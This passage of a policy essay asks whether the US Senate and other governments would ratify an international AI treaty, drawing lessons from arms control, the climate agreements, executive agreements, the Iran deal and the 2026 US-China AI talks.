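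Nobody in this fight seems to have argued that a danger was too far away. The convention's low priority explains much of the long wait before 2012, while party politics and concerns about sovereignty explain how the fight ended. The delay may have affected the outcome, because opponents were much better organized in 2012 than they appear to have been in 2004 or 2007. We can't tell whether the convention would have won 67 votes in either earlier year.

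### The treaty that passed

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, owning and using chemical weapons, and its inspections were the most intrusive that governments had negotiated at the time. The United States gave up little by joining, because Congress had decided in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile anyway. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the American chemical industry all supported the treaty. Even so, Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) report in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that it nearly failed. They campaigned for the treaty, so they may be harsher on its opponents than a neutral historian would be.

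The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, when Democrats controlled the Senate, but Clinton made little effort to get a vote before the Republicans took over in 1995. In September 1996, with a vote days away, the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, came out against the convention and the White House withdrew it. Clinton's advisers expected domestic issues to decide the election and did not want a fight over a treaty that few people knew about.

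Then a deadline forced them to act. The convention was to take effect six months after 65 countries ratified it, whether or not the United States was among them. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. If the United States stayed out, it would be a non-member alongside Libya and North Korea. Clinton included the treaty in his State of the Union address, and his new secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, lobbied Helms in his home state.

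The administration also made major concessions. It accepted 28 conditions on the treaty, some of which Krepon and colleagues think weakened inspections. It agreed to merge three agencies into the State Department, which Helms had wanted for years, to send changes to two other arms treaties to the Senate, and to give Helms's committee a say over overdue payments to the United Nations. Clinton denied that he had agreed to these in exchange for the vote. His national security adviser told reporters that in their place he would not have believed the denial either.

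On 24 April, five days before the deadline, the Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26. Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour, but the chairmen of the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees all voted no.

Public opinion favored the treaty but had little influence. In a February poll of 1,000 adults, 84% supported the convention. Two months later, its opponents released a poll of 900 Americans which they said showed overwhelming opposition to a "flawed" convention. Since the results differed so much, most respondents were probably reacting to the pollster's description of a treaty they had not heard of. Many people were not following foreign news either. Pew Research Center's *77% Fear Nuclear, Biological Terrorism* (1997) found that two weeks before the vote, 6% of Americans were following a summit between Clinton and the Russian president very closely. In the same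 poll, 77% saw a chance that terrorists would use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on an American city. As with AI today, many people believed in a danger without following what the government was doing about it.

The test ban failed only two and a half years later, with the same president, the same majority leader and about the same level of public support. One difference was that refusing the Chemical Weapons Convention, once 65 countries had ratified it, meant being left out of a treaty that was going ahead. The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States, have ratified it, so refusing it left things as they were. Opponents of the test ban had also left almost no room for conditions like those that won votes in 1997. And Lott's vote for the Chemical Weapons Convention had drawn such a backlash from conservatives that he did not want to face another.

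An AI treaty that began with the United States and China, as MIRI proposes, would resemble the test ban in this respect. If the Senate refused it, it would not go ahead without the United States, and there would be no deadline to create urgency.

### When other countries stall

China signed the test ban in 1996 and, like Russia, had not ratified it when the Senate voted. Legislators' indifference is an unlikely explanation for the delay, because the Standing Committee almost never blocks what the Party leadership wants. The rule about 44 states is a better one. Chinese ratification could not bring the treaty into force while the United States stayed out, so Beijing had little reason to go first, whatever it thought about the danger. The established nuclear powers stopped testing without being bound by the treaty. Twenty years after the negotiations ended, the Stimson Center, a Washington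 think tank, noted that they had not wanted to rule out testing completely.

The gas ban that the Senate approved in 1922 never took effect either. It needed French ratification, and France objected to the treaty's clauses on submarines. Linking issues can win votes, as it did at the Bonn summit, but here it blocked the gas ban.

The clearest case of treaties getting low priority outside the United States is Russia in the 1990s. According to Krepon and colleagues, President Boris Yeltsin would announce at summits that he intended to ratify a treaty, but would then turn to other concerns.

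### The treaties that never reach a vote

Outright rejections are rare. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The Senate has also rejected a treaty that did not address a threat. In December 2012 it voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the 66 needed that day, according to PolitiFact's *38 Republicans vote against ratification* (2012). The convention followed existing American law, so the 38 Republicans who opposed it were not judging how distant a threat was.

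Senate defeats are rare because a treaty can be stopped before any vote. The president or the committee can hold it back, the majority leader can keep it off the calendar, and the White House can withdraw it when it expects to lose. At the end of 1996, the Senate had not voted down any of the four treaties. But the Geneva Protocol had waited almost half a century for approval, the Law of the Sea convention had gone two years without a hearing, and the White House had just withdrawn the Chemical Weapons Convention.

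The voting record is a poor test of whether distance matters because it omits treaties that presidents never submitted. As an invented example, suppose governments could negotiate ten treaties against near dangers and ten against distant ones. Presidents submit eight of the treaties against near dangers, and the Senate approves seven. They submit only two against distant dangers, choosing ones that everybody likes, and the Senate approves both. The success rate among treaties that reached a vote is 88% for near dangers and 100% for distant ones, but among all 20 it is 70% and 20%. Nobody can supply the real numbers, because there is no list of treaties that presidents considered and dropped.

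Treaties that reach the Senate have usually attracted strong supporters and strong opponents, so it is easy to overlook neglect next to the more visible partisanship.

### Did distance decide any of these cases?

| Treaty | How near the danger seemed | What it asked of the United States | Main obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Near: armies had recently used gas | Give up using gas in war | Organized campaign, doubts that a ban would hold | Senate consent after 49 years |
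| Law of the Sea | No particular danger | Accept international rules at sea | Low priority, then sovereignty and party | No floor vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Fairly near: most people feared terrorist use | Accept inspections; it was already destroying its stock | Low priority, then party, sovereignty and doubts about inspections | Approved 74–26 |
| Test ban | Near: India and Pakistan had just tested | Make its halt to testing permanent | Party, doubts about cheating and old warheads | Rejected 48–51 |

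None of these treaties failed because senators thought the danger was far away. The Law of the Sea convention comes closest, because it had no urgent danger behind it and a president lost little by leaving it for another year. The president who delayed the two arms treaties of the 1990s believed in them but was busy with other things, which is evidence of low priority but not of disbelief.

Clinton could have sought a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention while Democrats ran the Senate, but he waited and then had to satisfy Helms. Low priority therefore did some of its damage indirectly, by giving opponents time to organize and gain power. This effect is weaker than what is required for the argument about AI, because it makes treaties slower and harder to ratify without ruling them out.

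The cases may still make an AI treaty look easier to ratify than it would be, because the arms treaties required Americans to give up little. The United States had already stopped nuclear testing and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so both treaties mainly served to bind other countries to do the same. A cap like MIRI's would stop work that American companies are doing now. Chemical manufacturers testified in favor of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas AI companies would probably lobby against a ban on their largest training runs. The convention won only seven votes more than it needed, even with industry support, a deadline and many concessions to its opponents.

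## What do the climate negotiations show about attention that builds slowly?

Governments have negotiated over climate change since 1990, while the evidence and public concern have grown. The US Senate has still not accepted a costly commitment from these negotiations, which suggests that slowly building attention may not be enough to bring a legislature to accept one.

The talks began in response to "growing scientific and public concern" (Congressional Research Service, 2013). They produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Industrialized countries said they would aim to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but they accepted no binding targets or deadlines. President George H. W. Bush sent the convention to the Senate on 8 September, and senators approved it on 7 October by a standing vote, without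 a roll call. In a statement on 13 October, Bush said the United States was the first industrialized nation to ratify it (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

The Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) contains speeches by some senators who supported the convention but did not believe in the danger. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky saw "no conclusive evidence of significant long-term global warming". Trent Lott of Mississippi cited a forecast that a carbon tax high enough to hold emissions at 1988 levels would cost more than 560,000 jobs. Both supported the convention because it required no such tax or emissions limit. McConnell had first obtained a public assurance from the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee that any binding target would come back to the Senate.

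The senators who complained about the convention wanted it to do more. Joe Biden called it "only a faint call to global action". He compared it to "pledge and review", a system in which each country sets its own commitments and the others review its progress. Critics had already dismissed that system as inadequate, but governments adopted it in Paris 23 years later.

### Five months before Kyoto

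In April 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 (Congressional Research Service, 1993). Most countries, including the United States, were soon off track to meet that target, so governments agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate binding cuts for industrialized countries and to exempt developing countries from new commitments.

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution written by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution, which had no legal force, advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that bound industrialized countries but not developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

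The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that the two sponsors disagreed about the science. Hagel thought scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem. Byrd thought human emissions were probably warming the planet and wanted action immediately, but he objected that cuts would achieve little while China built coal plants without limits, and that industry would move there. In the senator's calculation, the exemption lowered r, the share of the risk that a treaty would remove. With the invented numbers used earlier, cutting r from half to a tenth means that a fully attentive senator must see a 20% chance of disaster, rather than 4%, before supporting a treaty.

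The unanimous vote made the senators look more united than they were. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who accepted the science, voted yes after saying that the resolution was consistent with the Berlin decision, but Byrd then said that it was inconsistent with it.

Opponents of binding cuts organized before there was a treaty text. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, forecast the loss of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs, and manufacturers and farmers also testified against the cuts. The Clinton administration promised its own economic estimate for more than a year but gave up on it shortly before the vote, so senators who wanted a treaty had no official figures to cite in response.

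In Kyoto that December, American negotiators agreed to cut emissions to 7% below 1990 levels and accepted an exemption for developing countries that the Senate had advised against. Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate for approval. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019), Milkoreit treats this as a case of what Putnam called involuntary defection. The label is generous to Clinton, who had known of the Senate's objection for five months. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

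Europe is a partial counterexample, because attention that built slowly there did produce a binding commitment. The European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, persuaded Russia and others to join so that it could take effect in 2005, and by 2012 had cut emissions by more than it promised. But Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined a second round of cuts. These governments often said that the protocol could not work without the United States and China. Milkoreit concludes that the protocol had no significant effect on the climate.

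### Designing Paris around the Senate

President Obama assumed from the start that no new climate treaty would get two-thirds of the Senate's votes. His negotiators therefore proposed that each country set its own pledge, with no legal duty to meet it. An agreement that added only procedural duties could be made as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote.

Other governments refused this at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. As the talks collapsed, Obama negotiated a twelve-paragraph accord after midnight with Brazil, South Africa, India and China. Many of the excluded countries thought it was unfair to poorer nations and too weak to work. After Kyoto, they also doubted that an American president could deliver even a voluntary pledge.

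The Paris Agreement of December 2015 had nearly the same content. Milkoreit attributes the different reception largely to what American officials did in between. They worked out detailed rules for reviewing pledges, and in November 2014 Obama and the Chinese government announced their climate plans together. Obama also gained credibility by tightening vehicle standards and proposing limits on coal plants. He used executive action because a bill to cap emissions had failed in Congress in 2010.

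American negotiators also used the Senate as leverage, telling their partners that this was the only deal the United States could join. This gives some support to Schelling's idea that a constrained negotiator gets better terms, but the same constraint had not been enough in Copenhagen, where other governments did not yet want the deal.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments must submit pledges and take part in reviews, but need not keep the pledges. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong* (2017) criticized the agreement because a pledge could promise great achievements or nothing at all. The weak terms sped up ratification. The agreement took effect in under a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven.

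### Leaving, returning and leaving again

Commitments made this way proved easy to drop. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, returned on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the 21st Century Chronicle. Trump ordered both departures, and Biden signed the order to rejoin on his first day in office. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* reports that no other country has left.

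A Senate vote would not necessarily have made the commitment last. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) lists the convention among the 66 organizations and treaties covered by his memorandum. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 27 February 2026, with effect a year later. The United States probably stayed in the convention for more than three decades because it required so little of the country that no earlier president had much reason to leave.

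Senate approval might matter more for rejoining. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the withdrawal, thinks a new two-thirds vote would be nearly impossible to win, but that the next president could simply reverse the decision.

The 95 senators who voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution in 1997 had little influence on these choices. Sue Biniaz, who negotiated climate agreements for the State Department for about three decades, points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution also covered later climate agreements, yet it seems to have played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. In a 2026 interview on CleanLaw, a Harvard Law School podcast, she discussed the need for bipartisan consensus if climate action is to last. A foreign government considering an AI agreement of any form would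 have to think about who might win the next US presidential election.

### What happened to attention and emissions

Public attention builds unevenly. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then dramatic events alarm people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a newer issue takes over. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programs that governments created at the peak usually survive.

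Downs was writing about the environment, where public concern had risen much faster than conditions had changed. The climate talks fit the middle of Downs's cycle fairly well. Bush praised the "unprecedented speed" of the negotiations in 1992, and five years later senators were arguing over job losses. But these examples are of politicians, and lobbying may have influenced them more than any change in public mood.

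Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment* reports that by the 1990s, large majorities of Americans in every social group were committed to a healthy environment, but most had turned their attention elsewhere. American voters now hold a similar combination of views about AI. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post on Downs's essay, observes that only the economy has consistently ranked high in answers to Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem.

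Emissions rose throughout this period. The figures below come from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), except the 2015 figure, which is derived from the finding in CICERO's *Global fossil co₂ emissions continue a persistent rise* (2025) that emissions were 10% higher in 2025 than ten years before.

| Period | Attention in the United States | Climate agreements | Fossil CO₂ worldwide, billion tonnes a year |
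|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1970 | Sudden surge of interest in the environment (Downs) | None | About 9 in 1960 |
| 1990s | Broad concern, attention elsewhere (Resources for the Future) | Convention in 1992, Kyoto in 1997 | About 25 in 2000 |
| 2009–2015 | Growing support for action, divided by party (Milkoreit) | Copenhagen in 2009, Paris in 2015 | More than 33 in 2010, about 35 in 2015 |

CSIRO projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions for 2026. The clearest dips on its chart coincided with the oil crises, the Soviet collapse, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and none coincided with a climate agreement.

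Emissions growth has slowed, though. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) cites an estimate that CO₂ emissions rose 18.4% in the decade before Paris and 1.2% in the decade after. The 1.2% figure is far below CICERO's 10%, probably because it includes emissions from clearing land as well as from fossil fuels. Mongabay also reports that projected warming by 2100 has fallen from 4°C to 2.6°C. The Paris Agreement is only partly responsible, since solar and wind power became much cheaper thanks to new technology and to policies that some governments had adopted earlier.

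### What carries over to AI

Washington accepted an undemanding climate commitment first, and a stricter one never followed. MIRI's plan for AI also begins with undemanding steps, such as advance notice of large training runs, and McConnell's 1992 assurance shows a risk of that approach. Senators who approve a first step can demand that anything stricter come back to them, so the first step does little to make the second easier. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* reports that the Bush administration promised to bring binding emissions targets back to the Senate.

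The costs of cutting emissions would have come before the benefits, and they were much easier to locate. Lott had a forecast that a carbon tax would eliminate manufacturing jobs by 2000, including more than 21,000 in Texas and 15,000 in Florida. Nobody could tell a Texan senator how much damage the tax would spare Texas. A cap on AI training would have the same problem, because companies can count the projects they would cancel but nobody can count the disasters avoided. The local losses might be easier to defend than those from a carbon tax, though, since many communities do not want the data centers.

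Industry is likely to organize early again, and AI companies already have the money and expertise to do so. A government that wanted a treaty would benefit from having its own cost estimate ready, which the Clinton administration did not. Climate policy eventually gained support from clean energy companies, which profited from it and lobbied for it. A training cap seems unlikely to gain similar business support, because it would not create a cheaper substitute for the largest models.

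### What does not carry over

Climate damage accumulates, so a late agreement is still worth having. Each tonne a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whether it does so in 1997 or 2026. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an agreement signed after someone builds it might be worth nothing.

Climate agreements also need many participants. According to Milkoreit, the four largest emitters (China, the United States, the European Union and India) produced 55% of emissions in 2015. An AI agreement could begin with two countries that are far ahead of the rest. Because it would bind both, it would avoid Byrd's main objection.

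A country that secretly continues AI training might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, while one that keeps burning coal gains at most some of their factories. Pledges that each government sets for itself are therefore riskier for AI, because a state that kept its promise could lose far more than money if a rival broke its own. However, a government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to stop alone that it lacks with emissions. Stopping a dangerous training run protects its people from that run whatever other countries do, whereas most of the benefit of an American emissions cut goes to other countries.

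The largest difference between climate and AI may be how much time governments have. Kyoto came 5 years after the climate convention, Copenhagen 17 and Paris 23. If governments signed an equally weak convention on AI in 2026 and moved at the same speed, they would reach the equivalent of Kyoto in 2031 and of Paris in 2049. Most of the security specialists surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems by 2032. Training methods would also keep improving, so a cap on computation proposed in 2026 would be far too loose by 2031.

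## Can leaders make agreements that need no ratification?

American presidents make most of the country's international agreements without sending them to the Senate as treaties. In a 2001 study for the Senate, the Congressional Research Service counted 60 treaties and 27 other agreements in the fifty years after 1789. For 1939 to 1989 it counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so about 94% did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president who wanted an AI agreement might therefore seem to have an easy way around an indifferent Senate.

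### Four forms of agreement

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to approve, since it needs 67 votes when every senator takes part. A congressional-executive agreement is equally binding under international law, but Congress approves it through ordinary legislation in both houses. Usually Congress authorizes the president in advance to negotiate on a subject and never votes on the result. Sometimes it votes on a finished text, as it did in 1993 on the North American Free Trade Agreement. The Senate approved that agreement by 61 to 38, too few votes for a treaty. Congress also used ordinary legislation in 1972 to approve a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers, so such agreements can limit weapons.

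In *Treaties' End*, the law professor Oona Hathaway (2008) counted 375 treaties and 2,744 congressional-executive agreements between 1980 and 2000. Hathaway wants congressional-executive agreements to replace treaties for nearly every purpose. Many treaties have no domestic effect until both houses pass a further law, whereas one vote on a congressional-executive agreement can both approve the deal and change domestic law. Hathaway also thinks presidents would find it harder to abandon such an agreement alone, because doing so would go against a statute.

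An AI agreement approved by an ordinary bill would be only a little easier to pass than a treaty. Opponents could still block the bill in the Senate unless 60 senators voted to end debate, and those votes would have to come from the same senators who give AI little weight now. Congress sometimes agrees in advance to a simple majority vote, mainly on trade, but it would have to care about an AI agreement before it did that.

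A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces and conducting diplomacy. It binds the country internationally without a vote in Congress, but its subject must fall within those powers. A 1961 law also forbids any commitment that would limit American forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. That law might well cover a binding promise to restrict autonomous weapons.

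A non-binding understanding has no legal force, so the president can make one without anyone's permission. No complete count of these exists, partly because for most of American history nobody had to report them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the text of binding agreements within 60 days. An amended version, in effect since September 2023, requires monthly reports and publication, and also covers non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, but it still gives Congress no vote. It also exempts non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding about military AI could go unreported.

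The table applies the senator's arithmetic to the four forms. It uses the same invented numbers as before, in which the agreement halves the risk of disaster but brings each decision-maker a loss of 2, and the disaster would do damage of 100.

| Form | Who must agree in Washington | Binding abroad? | Belief in disaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | Yes | about 24% |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 60 senators and a House majority | Yes | about 20% |
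| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | 8% |
| Non-binding understanding | The president | No | 8% |

The last two rows make the president's position look stronger than it is, because they assume that a president acting alone could remove as much risk as Congress could, which is usually untrue for AI.

### Why governments choose informal deals

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four reasons why governments leave agreements informal. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, want to avoid ratification, expect to change the terms later, or be in a hurry. Lipson's examples include the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise that would have been hard to defend in public.

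Informal agreements are harder to rely on than treaties. A government that breaks a treaty does so publicly and damages its reputation with every other partner, but breaking a vague or private understanding does much less damage. On Lipson's account, governments should therefore choose informal deals where speed matters and cheating would do little harm, and formal ones where a betrayal would be dangerous. By that reasoning, an incident hotline could be informal, but a cap on training would call for a formal agreement because a rival that cheated might gain a lasting lead.

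### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. American policy already required human control of nuclear launches, and neither country had announced a plan to give it up. The statement provides for no inspections and would be very hard to enforce.

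At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration agreed to hold new talks with China on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. On this view, even an official who cares only about beating China has a reason to attend.

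Bessent proposed the incident alerts on 20 September, presenting them as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has pressed most consistently to reopen. China did not answer the proposal at first. On 24 September its commerce ministry said only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

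The next night, the two governments announced the outcome of the Washington summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gave the American account, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel for China. The negotiations took five days, as Lipson would expect of an informal deal between governments in a hurry.

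The US and Chinese governments' public statements on the summit each have about three sentences on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese document as light on details. Hours before the White House published its statement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished meeting without a formal AI agreement. This remained true afterwards, because the two governments issued press statements rather than a signed agreement.

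Publicly, the AI channel is less clearly defined than the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators compared it. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in June 1963 through a signed memorandum, whose annex specified the equipment at each end and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents the AI channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

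China's negotiators seem to have noticed the same gaps. A person close to them said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account said the two sides still had to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one.

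These details matter because a government has good reasons to keep quiet. An alert about an escaped model would show a rival that the model exists, what it can do and that its developer lost control of it. If nobody has defined a reportable incident, officials can decide afterwards that an embarrassing one did not qualify, without breaking any promise.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The US government said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026", according to the texts that ChinaTechNews reproduces. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred the question to another department.

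On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described this as a new dialogue in Shenzhen for sharing testing methods.

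There is no public evidence that officials held such a session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks and that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri, writing in the opinion pages of the news agency Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month. The two governments could claim that the leaders' conversation was the exchange, but then the first test of the new dialogue was a few sentences at a summit on many other subjects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

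### The military understanding after Shenzhen

The most ambitious claim came from Bessent alone. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives three versions of the promise from that interview: that humans are involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

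These commitments differ in what they cover. The first would apply to a missile defense system that fires at an incoming warhead without waiting for an operator, because firing is a military decision, though hardly a major operation. The third would allow AI to choose every target once a general had approved the operation. A lawyer would need to know which commitment the leaders meant, and no published text makes that clear.

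Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention a military pledge. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks the same day, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), so Trump and Xi had a good occasion to publish a pledge on military AI if both had wanted to. This does not show that Bessent was wrong. Xi may have agreed with a general remark that Bessent then described as a deal, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicize the deal. But until China confirms it, the understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing.

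A written commitment on AI may instead come from the military side of the relationship. ABC News reports that at the September summit the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Negotiators could add rules on AI-enabled weapons to a document like that, which would at least give soldiers written rules to follow.

### Declarations by larger groups

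Other governments chose a non-binding agreement that autumn. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to let outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the document has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies can make promises that their governments have no law to impose, but those promises don't bind competitors that don't sign.

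Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to build a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term was due to end about five weeks later, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading. Trump had already told the UN in September that he rejected global control of AI.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which governments would agree that humans must always control AI. His office said the compact would also cover disclosure of dangers and independent checks, and that Britain would pursue it as G20 president in 2027. Burnham has one advantage over Guterres, because the United States and China both belong to the G20 and attend its summits. But a text that Trump and Xi could both accept would probably look much like their September statements.

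### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that a president can make a substantial agreement without ratification, and also how such a deal can end. Iran agreed to cut its installed uranium-enriching centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and admit international inspectors. In return, the United States and its partners lifted sanctions. The State Department said the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and nobody signed it.

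The Iran nuclear deal demanded far more than a hotline agreement, but the American part needed no new law. Congress had allowed the president to waive the main sanctions, and Obama promised to do so. The expensive physical changes all took place in Iran.

Congress still insisted on a say. In May 2015 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a law that froze the sanctions waivers while Congress reviewed the Iran nuclear deal and allowed Congress to pass a resolution of disapproval. The law left the deal's opponents to find the votes. A treaty needs 67 supporters in the Senate, whereas blocking this deal required 60 Senate votes to end debate and then two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the disapproval resolution and 42 voted against, so the deal survived with the support of a minority of the Senate.

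With the invented numbers above, an arrangement like this needs the support of only the 34 senators who could sustain a veto. The 34th most attentive senator gives the issue a weight of 0.33 and would support the deal if they put the chance of disaster at about 12%, half the level needed under the treaty rule. A president seeking an AI deal could reasonably ask Congress for such a law.

The Iran nuclear deal was vulnerable because Congress had not approved it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

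Governments negotiating with the United States have to allow for the chance that a later president will withdraw. Suppose a deal requires the other side to give up 10 units of value at the start and returns 4 a year for as long as the United States complies. The other side breaks even after two and a half years. Sanctions relief under the Iran deal had lasted about two years and four months when Trump withdrew. A Chinese leader who expected a similar lifespan would refuse such a deal or demand much more at the start. The same leader could accept a hotline without worrying about the next US election, because setting one up requires giving up almost nothing.

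Ratification would only partly protect an agreement from later presidents, since Trump has also ordered withdrawal from the climate convention that the Senate approved in 1992. But a ratified treaty at least shows a foreign government that 67 senators voted for the deal, and many of them will still be in office under the next president.

### Why limits on training need a law

A president can promise another government that American companies will not train models above a certain size, but the promise alone does not bind the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it ruled that a president could not turn an international obligation into binding domestic law where Congress had not done so. The Senate had approved the treaty in that case, so even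 an AI treaty that won 67 Senate votes might not bind companies without a further statute.

Existing laws give the president some power over AI companies. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. It had only required reporting, and its threshold was a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. If a president tried to stretch the same law into a ban, well-funded AI companies would sue.

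This changes the last two rows of the table. Suppose a president acting alone can remove only 5% of the risk instead of half, because companies remain free to do as they like. If the political cost is still 2, the president would agree only if they believed disaster was at least 80% likely, compared with 8% when the deal removed half the risk. If the political cost is only 0.1, as it might be for a hotline, the threshold falls to 4%. Presidents who avoid Congress will therefore tend to make agreements that have a low political cost and remove little risk, even when they are worried.

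Chips are a partial exception. Moving privately owned chips inside the United States into monitored facilities would need legislation, but a 2018 statute gives the executive branch wide control over chip exports. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy under license. The administration could change that by regulation, so a president could offer China better chips in return for restraint, much as Obama offered Iran relief from sanctions.

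Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and Congress has been pressing for tighter controls. Beijing would also want a reason to stop its companies' large training runs while American companies continued theirs. The Party's leaders can probably order Chinese companies to comply within weeks, but an American president would have to ask Congress, so identical promises from the two governments would not be equally reliable.

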